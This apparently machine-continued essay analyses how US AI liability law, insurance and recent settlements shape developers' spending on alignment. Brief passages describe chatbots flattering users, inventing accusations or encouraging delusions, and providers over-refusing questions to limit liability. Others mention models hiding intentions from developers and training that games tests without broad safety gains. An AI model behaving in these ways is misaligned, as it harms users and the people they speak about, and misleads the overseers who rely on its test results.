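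The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts some state AI laws where they conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. EPIC is right that neither an executive order nor a policy statement can repeal a state law, though the task force can ask judges to strike one down.

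Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have written the leading House proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, is narrower. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines those risks as incidents such as a cyberattack that contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

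The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and state rules on how companies deploy and use AI. Ordinary negligence and defamation claims would therefore survive, and California's chatbot law most likely would too. That law's yearly count of crisis referrals is a kind of incident report, but it doesn't concern catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard and let stronger state laws stand. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the July version as still in committee in September. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before a Democratic majority takes over the House in January.

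## How legal status changes what developers spend on alignment

Congress and the courts are deciding who pays when a personalized AI system hurts someone. Their decision affects how much a company gains by preventing the injury. Alignment is work to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend without harming others. It costs money, and part of the benefit goes to people like Doe, who aren't customers. A developer that considers only its own costs will spend too little on alignment unless the law, its customers or its reputation makes it bear the cost of the harm.

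### One safeguard under five rules

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $20 million on a safeguard, such as extra training that makes its chatbot less likely to invent accusations or encourage delusions. The developer expects the safeguard to reduce the harm the chatbot causes from $80 million to $30 million. Society gains, because $20 million prevents $50 million of harm, but the developer's own costs depend on the legal rule.

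| Rule | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | Does buying it save money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $20 million | No |
| Strict liability | $80 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Negligence | $80 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Liability only for a company that exercises control | $0 | $50 million | No |
| Strict liability, with a disclaimer that cuts payments to a fifth | $16 million | $26 million | No |

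A developer that buys the safeguard must still pay for the remaining $30 million of harm under strict liability. Under negligence, it doesn't pay for that harm if a court accepts the safeguard as reasonable care. The safeguard therefore reduces the developer's liability by $60 million under negligence but only $30 million under strict liability.

Under the fourth rule, which Prodigy faced after *Stratton Oakmont*, a company that tries to control its service becomes liable for whatever it misses. A rule triggered by personalization could similarly discourage safeguards, because some safeguards are personalized. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's mention of suicidal thoughts can be more careful the next time they talk. If a company loses its immunity by using personal data, it may find it cheaper not to keep what the user told the chatbot.

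The zero in the first row is too low for most real companies, because bad publicity and lost customers also cost money. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update four months before the Raines sued. But customers can only punish harm they notice and care about, and they may not notice a false statement about a stranger.

Negligence gives developers no incentive to buy safeguards that courts don't know about, a weakness the table doesn't show. Suppose the developer's researchers find another safeguard, which costs $5 million and would cut the remaining harm from $30 million to $15 million. Under strict liability, the developer buys the safeguard because its total cost falls from $50 million to $40 million. Under negligence, if no judge or expert witness has heard of the method, the developer is already careful enough without it. It doesn't buy the safeguard, since doing so would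 raise its total cost from $20 million to $25 million.

Companies therefore have an incentive to adopt known good practice under negligence, and under strict liability they also have an incentive to develop better methods, which matters because the field's methods are still immature. But under strict liability a developer owes $30 million even if it has taken every sensible precaution, which could keep a useful product off the market.

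### Disclaimers, ignorance and refusals

The last row of the table shows how easily a disclaimer can remove a developer's incentive to buy the safeguard. A developer that expects to pay a share *s* of the harm saves money by buying the safeguard only when 80*s* is greater than 20 + 30*s*, that is, when *s* is above 40 percent. If a disclaimer lowers the share to 20 percent, the developer would lose money by buying the safeguard, even though the harm to other people hasn't changed.

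Some disclaimers reduce harm. The journalist in *Walters* had seen warnings and didn't believe the false summary. If a warning persuades Dana to check court records before she repeats an accusation, it protects Doe as well as the provider. If she ignores it, Doe still loses the kitchen jobs and may recover less in damages.

The share of the harm that a provider pays for also falls when victims don't sue or can't prove their case. Personalization makes both more likely because Doe may never learn what the chatbot told Dana. A provider of a highly personalized service could be legally responsible for everything its system says and still expect to pay for less than 40 percent of the harm.

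Liability can also make it risky for a company to study its own product. The states that sued Meta relied heavily on the company's internal research and messages, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). A cautious lawyer could conclude that a company should run fewer studies. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the states now suing OpenAI cite, among other things, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A company could avoid that kind of claim by not making such a pledge.

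Courts can reduce a company's incentive to avoid alignment research by asking what a careful company would have known. Legislators can also require tests or reports. Neither measure fully removes the risk that a jury will treat an honest internal warning as an admission of fault.

Refusing to answer is another cheap way to reduce liability, because few people will sue over an answer they never got. A person who gets good medical information from a chatbot may avoid a serious illness, while the provider earns only a small part of a monthly subscription. If the provider must pay for all the harm from bad answers but receives little of the benefit from good ones, it has a reason to refuse too many questions.

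### Platforms and businesses that cannot pay

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies a similar problem for hosts. It models a platform that gives businesses access to its users. Some of the businesses are harmful, and the platform can identify them only by paying for audits. If harmful businesses could pay for all the damage they did, making them fully liable would be enough, and the platform wouldn't need to be liable. Platform liability becomes useful when those businesses are out of reach, as scammers like those in *Bouck* often are.

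A liable platform can raise its price or spend more on audits. Raising the price works only if harmful businesses are less willing to pay than honest ones. A scammer who will never pay damages may value access more than an honest advertiser does. In that case, a higher price would drive the honest advertiser away first, so the platform has to audit instead.

Hua and Spier reached a result about how much the platform should pay. In another invented example, a scammer values each contact with a user at $40, and an honest advertiser values it at $30. The scam costs the user $100 half the time, and the honest ad costs the user the same amount one time in ten. Nobody can collect from either advertiser. The platform can't tell the two apart, so it charges both $30.

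Society loses $10 on each contact with the scammer, since the user's expected loss of $50 exceeds the scammer's $40 benefit. The platform's incentive depends on how much of each $100 loss it must repay:

- If it pays nothing, it earns $30 from each contact and has no reason to look for scammers.
- If it pays $80, it takes in $30 and expects to pay out $40, so it loses $10. That equals society's loss, and it audits the right amount.
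- If it pays the full $100, it loses $20 and spends too much on audits.

The best level of liability is therefore $80 rather than the full $100, but this result depends on a debatable assumption. Hua and Spier count everyone's gains, including the $10 a scammer keeps after paying the platform. Anyone who thinks a scammer's profit shouldn't count would make the platform pay the full $100. A better reason for less than full liability is that real audits also remove honest people's ads and posts.

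In another version of the model, users decide whether to accept each transaction. Platform liability is unnecessary there if users can see how hard the platform looks for harmful sellers and take all of the harm into account. Neither condition fits a chatbot well, because Dana can't observe how the company trained it and doesn't bear Doe's losses. Hua and Spier also mention children among the users who underweight risks to their future selves. Their model therefore supports liability more strongly for harm to children and outsiders than for harm to an informed adult.

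The model covers hosts, so it doesn't apply directly when a chatbot falsely says someone was convicted of a crime. In that case the company itself causes the harm, not a scammer using its service, and by Hua and Spier's reasoning it should pay for all of the harm if it can afford to.

### Harm larger than the company

Some companies couldn't pay all the damages they might owe. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person or company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to those assets. For example, someone with $30,000 in assets will take the same care whether an accident would make them liable for $30,000 or $100,000.

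The same thing can happen to the developer in the first example. Suppose the $80 million of expected harm comes from a 1 percent chance of an $8 billion disaster, and the $20 million safeguard cuts that chance to 0.375 percent. The safeguard still reduces the expected harm to $30 million, but a developer can't pay out more than it owns.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability: cost without / with the safeguard | Negligence: cost without / with the safeguard |
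|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million / $23.75 million | $10 million / $20 million |
| $2.5 billion | $25 million / $29.4 million | $25 million / $20 million |
| $8 billion | $80 million / $50 million | $80 million / $20 million |

The smallest developer doesn't buy the safeguard under either rule, and the largest buys it under both. The middle one buys it only under negligence. Shavell proved the general result that negligence influences some companies that are too poor for strict liability to affect, because careful companies escape liability completely under negligence. The choice between the rules is difficult for AI because strict liability does more to encourage new safety methods, but negligence does more to discipline a company that a disaster would bankrupt.

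*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes holding developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, even without proof of malice or recklessness. These damages would make the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has the money.

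The developer with $1 billion would leave $7 billion of the disaster's harm unpaid, and a 1 percent chance of disaster makes that $70 million in expected harm. If the same flaw has a 10 percent chance of first causing a minor accident that reaches court, an extra award of $700 million in that case would add $70 million to the developer's expected costs. With the $10 million it already expected to pay, its expected costs would equal the full expected harm of $80 million.

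The arithmetic is correct, but a court would have trouble applying it. Jurors would have to estimate the probability and size of an event that never happened. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident did $5 million of damage, an award of $700 million would be 140 times the compensation. The proposal also fails if the catastrophe is the first serious failure, because there would be no earlier case in which to collect damages.

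Another approach is to make developers buy insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version modeled on nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit, and would have to insure against that liability. No one else would be liable to outsiders for those events. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this kind of rule as suited to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that don't involve product claims, so it would do little for Doe or the Raines.

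Compulsory insurance helps only if insurers can recognize a careful developer and charge it less. Shavell noted that an insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but often can't check how its people behave. If no one can monitor an insured company, it may become less careful because someone else will pay for the harm. Alignment is harder to check than a safety device but easier than people's behavior. An insurer can ask for test results, but good results may only show that the developer trained its model for those tests. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell added that such requirements can exclude small companies whose activities would have been worthwhile.

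### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers have begun limiting their exposure to claims over generative AI. The law firm Fenwick describes a standard exclusion under which a business's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or "personal or advertising injury" (which usually includes defamation) caused by generative AI. A retailer whose licensed chatbot called Doe a fraudster might therefore have to pay its own lawyers.

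The exclusion, drafted by ISO, which writes standard wording for American insurers, was already on thousands of policies by September (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Two months earlier, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described growing interest in three such exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted there, expected rapid adoption but said nobody yet knew how broad each insurer's version would be.

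Even the largest developers may be unable to insure fully against a catastrophe. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic had warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. Its insurance had also not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This supports Shavell's concern about harm that exceeds what a company can pay, though a prospectus is meant to list risks and gives little indication of how likely they are.

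The legal theory a plaintiff chooses can affect whether insurance covers the defendant. In February 2026, a Delaware judge held that Meta's insurers had no duty to pay for its defense in the social media addiction suits, because the policies covered accidents and the plaintiffs described deliberate design choices. Goldman writes in *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings* that Meta's defense could cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. A plaintiff who gets around Section 230 by blaming a company's design may therefore also remove the insurance that would have paid the damages.

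This probably gives Meta a stronger incentive to be careful, because it can afford to pay damages and can't pass the cost to an insurer. If the company is small, the same exclusion may just mean the victim collects nothing.

### What happened after FOSTA

Congress has cut back Section 230 before, and the results suggest how AI companies might react. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law in April 2018, made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also removed Section 230 protection against some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

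Craigslist closed its personal ads within two days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill. It said it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of the ads were from people looking for dates or friends, and the company couldn't easily separate these from the few that involved trafficking. Craigslist's explanation makes the closure unusually good evidence that losing immunity, and not just general criticism, caused a company to withdraw a service.

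The wider effects are harder to attribute to FOSTA. Five days before it took effect, federal agents used older laws to seize Backpage, the leading site for commercial sex ads. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that much of the market had moved to sites run from abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence. Both Backpage's closure and FOSTA could have contributed to that move.

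The auditors also found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once by March 2021, partly because older laws already worked. No one had won damages under that provision. For *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online. About 72 percent said their finances had become less stable after FOSTA. The respondents weren't a random sample, and many had lost Backpage at the same time, so the survey can't show how much of the instability FOSTA caused.

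In 2022 the Ninth Circuit read the exception for civil suits narrowly. It held that victims suing Reddit had to show that the company itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking, not just that it had failed to remove illegal images. Craigslist had closed its personals section four years earlier, before companies knew how the court would read the exception. A company deciding whether to withdraw a service will often act on the worst outcome its lawyers fear, and it may not restore the service even if a later ruling shows that the risk was small.

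FOSTA is an imperfect guide to how AI companies would respond to liability. Personal ads were a minor part of Craigslist's business, but conversation is a chatbot company's main product, and the company is unlikely to give it up because of a new liability rule. It is more likely to withdraw from particular subjects or groups of users. The response to FOSTA suggests that it will choose those that earn it little and that its lawyers consider riskiest.

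### OpenAI and Character.AI

OpenAI announced parental controls on September 2, 2025, about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, and released them on September 29. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT won't work, and turn off memory. If software detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parents if the danger seems acute.

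Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) placed the controls among the changes that the company announced after the Raines sued. The suit may not have prompted the controls, since OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) stated that the work had already begun earlier that year. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also advised the company on the controls.

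A company being sued has a reason to say that it had already planned its improvements, but engineers are unlikely to have designed and built the whole system in a month. The suit probably affected when OpenAI announced the controls, and perhaps how much they included, more than whether they would exist. Internal schedules from before August 2025 would settle the question, and the plaintiffs may obtain them.

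Character.AI went further in October 2025, five months after Judge Conway let Megan Garcia's suit continue. It announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the change to growing pressure from lawmakers as well as lawsuits, so the effect of liability alone is unclear here too.

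This was a withdrawal, much like Craigslist's. It kept many children away from the chatbots but did not make the chatbots any safer for a vulnerable 19-year-old. It may also have created a new risk. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers attached to the characters might harm themselves when they lost access. The company had reduced their hours gradually and offered lists of mental health resources. Halpern's prediction doesn't establish that anyone came to harm.

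### The Meta settlement

The causal link is much clearer for Meta, because the states dropped their claims in exchange for specific changes. The company settled on August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland, California, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Meta's main agreement provides for up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta (2026) put the guaranteed part at about $12.7 billion over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on whether YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make matching payments.

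The changes apply to users under 18. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), they include:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., with the same exception;
- no notifications overnight or during school hours by default;
- no display of like counts;
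- the option of a feed that isn't personalized;
- an independent auditor with broad access to the company's information.

Section 230 affected the timing of this deal. EPIC, which had filed a brief against Meta, said the settlement was possible because the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal. Meta may also have been thinking about other cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the March verdict in Los Angeles included $4.2 million in damages against Meta. Meta can easily afford that once, but 3,000 such awards would cost $12.6 billion. The settlement with the states doesn't end private suits like the one in Los Angeles.

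It is less clear how much the deal changed Meta's product. EPIC pointed out that many of the terms match existing state requirements or features Meta already claimed to offer. The non-personalized feed is optional, and Meta can still use behavioral data to make the ordinary feed more engaging. Infinite scroll also remains, according to an expert quoted in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The Center for Digital Democracy made the same criticism in the title of *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026).

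These critics are right that the ranking system remains in place, but they undervalue the time limits. A teenager who can use Instagram for only two hours a day will lose less sleep, however well the ranking works. The limits address the kind of harm that the design theory covers best, but they do little about a dangerous clip that a teenager sees in the first ten minutes.

The deal also gives Meta a legal reason to analyze more personal data, although the suit was about services that exploited such data. Meta must estimate whether each user is an adult, a teenager or a child under 13, and must watch for conduct suggesting that an earlier estimate was wrong. EFF (2026) noted that the agreement limits how often Meta may mistake a minor for an adult, but not how often it may mistake an adult for a minor. A company facing penalties for only one of these errors will tend to make the other.

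The clause about competitors is relevant to the cost of any safeguard. Meta argued that teenagers who meet a limit on one app move to another. If that is true, a company that acts alone pays for the safeguard and also loses customers, while some of the harm continues elsewhere. In the opening example, losing $35 million of business would raise the cost of the safeguard from $20 million to $55 million, and it would no longer be worth buying even under strict liability. A rule that applied to every company would reduce that loss. Meta also benefits if its rivals have to accept the same limits, so it has an interest in making this argument.

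### Which alignment work lawsuits pay for

Most of these changes are controls around a product, such as age checks, time limits, alerts and bans. They can prevent injuries, but they don't make a model more honest or less likely to flatter users. Lawsuits encourage such measures because a plaintiff can point to a missing feature and a company can show a judge that it has since added the feature.

In September 2025, OpenAI also announced a change closer to alignment. It would soon send some conversations that show signs of acute distress to models that follow its safety guidelines more consistently. It later described new tests of how its models respond to emotional distress. Lawsuits may well have encouraged this work, because the Raines and other families had sued over conversations like these.

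Liability gives developers much less reason to fund research on problems that haven't yet injured anyone. A study of whether a model hides its intentions from its developers might prevent an enormous loss, but there is no injured person to sue if a developer skips it. State governments can fill part of this gap because they can sometimes sue without an injured customer. Bernard and Hendrix reported that Iowa's suit includes a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. If such claims succeed, companies will have a financial reason to control their models during tests as well as after release.

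Even when a suit leads a company to retrain a model, the improvement may be narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its behavior in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though advising is a very different task. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

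A company sued over one kind of conversation has an obvious reason to train its model on examples of that conversation. The experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that the model could then do well on similar examples, including those an opposing expert would probably use, without becoming safer elsewhere. This is a reason to suspect that lawsuits lead to narrow fixes, but it isn't evidence that they have, because Kutasov and colleagues studied training methods and not how companies react to lawsuits. They also didn't test conversations involving suicidal users or defamation.

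The opening example shows when a narrow fix would be cheaper. Suppose $20 million of the $80 million in expected harm comes from the kind of conversation people sue over. A narrow fix costs $5 million and cuts that part to $2 million, but leaves the other $60 million unchanged. The original safeguard, which costs $20 million, reduces every kind of harm by the same proportion, so it cuts the part that leads to suits to $7.5 million.

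| | No change | Narrow fix | Broad safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm to others | $80 million | $62 million | $30 million |
| Developer's cost if it pays for all harm | $80 million | $67 million | $50 million |
| Developer's cost if it pays only for the harm people sue over | $20 million | $7 million | $27.5 million |

A developer that pays only for the harm people sue over chooses the narrow fix, which leaves more than twice as much harm as the broad safeguard it would choose if it had to pay for all the harm. Negligence law could also encourage the narrow fix if judges ask only whether the company fixed the problem it knew about.

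Courts and state officials could discourage narrow fixes by the way they test compliance. Meta's auditor will check whether the company has carried out the measures it agreed to, which works for measures like time limits and notifications. A settlement over a language model could instead require an auditor to write new test conversations, keep them from the developer, and include situations unlike those in the lawsuit. The developer would then have a reason to pay for training that carries over to new situations.
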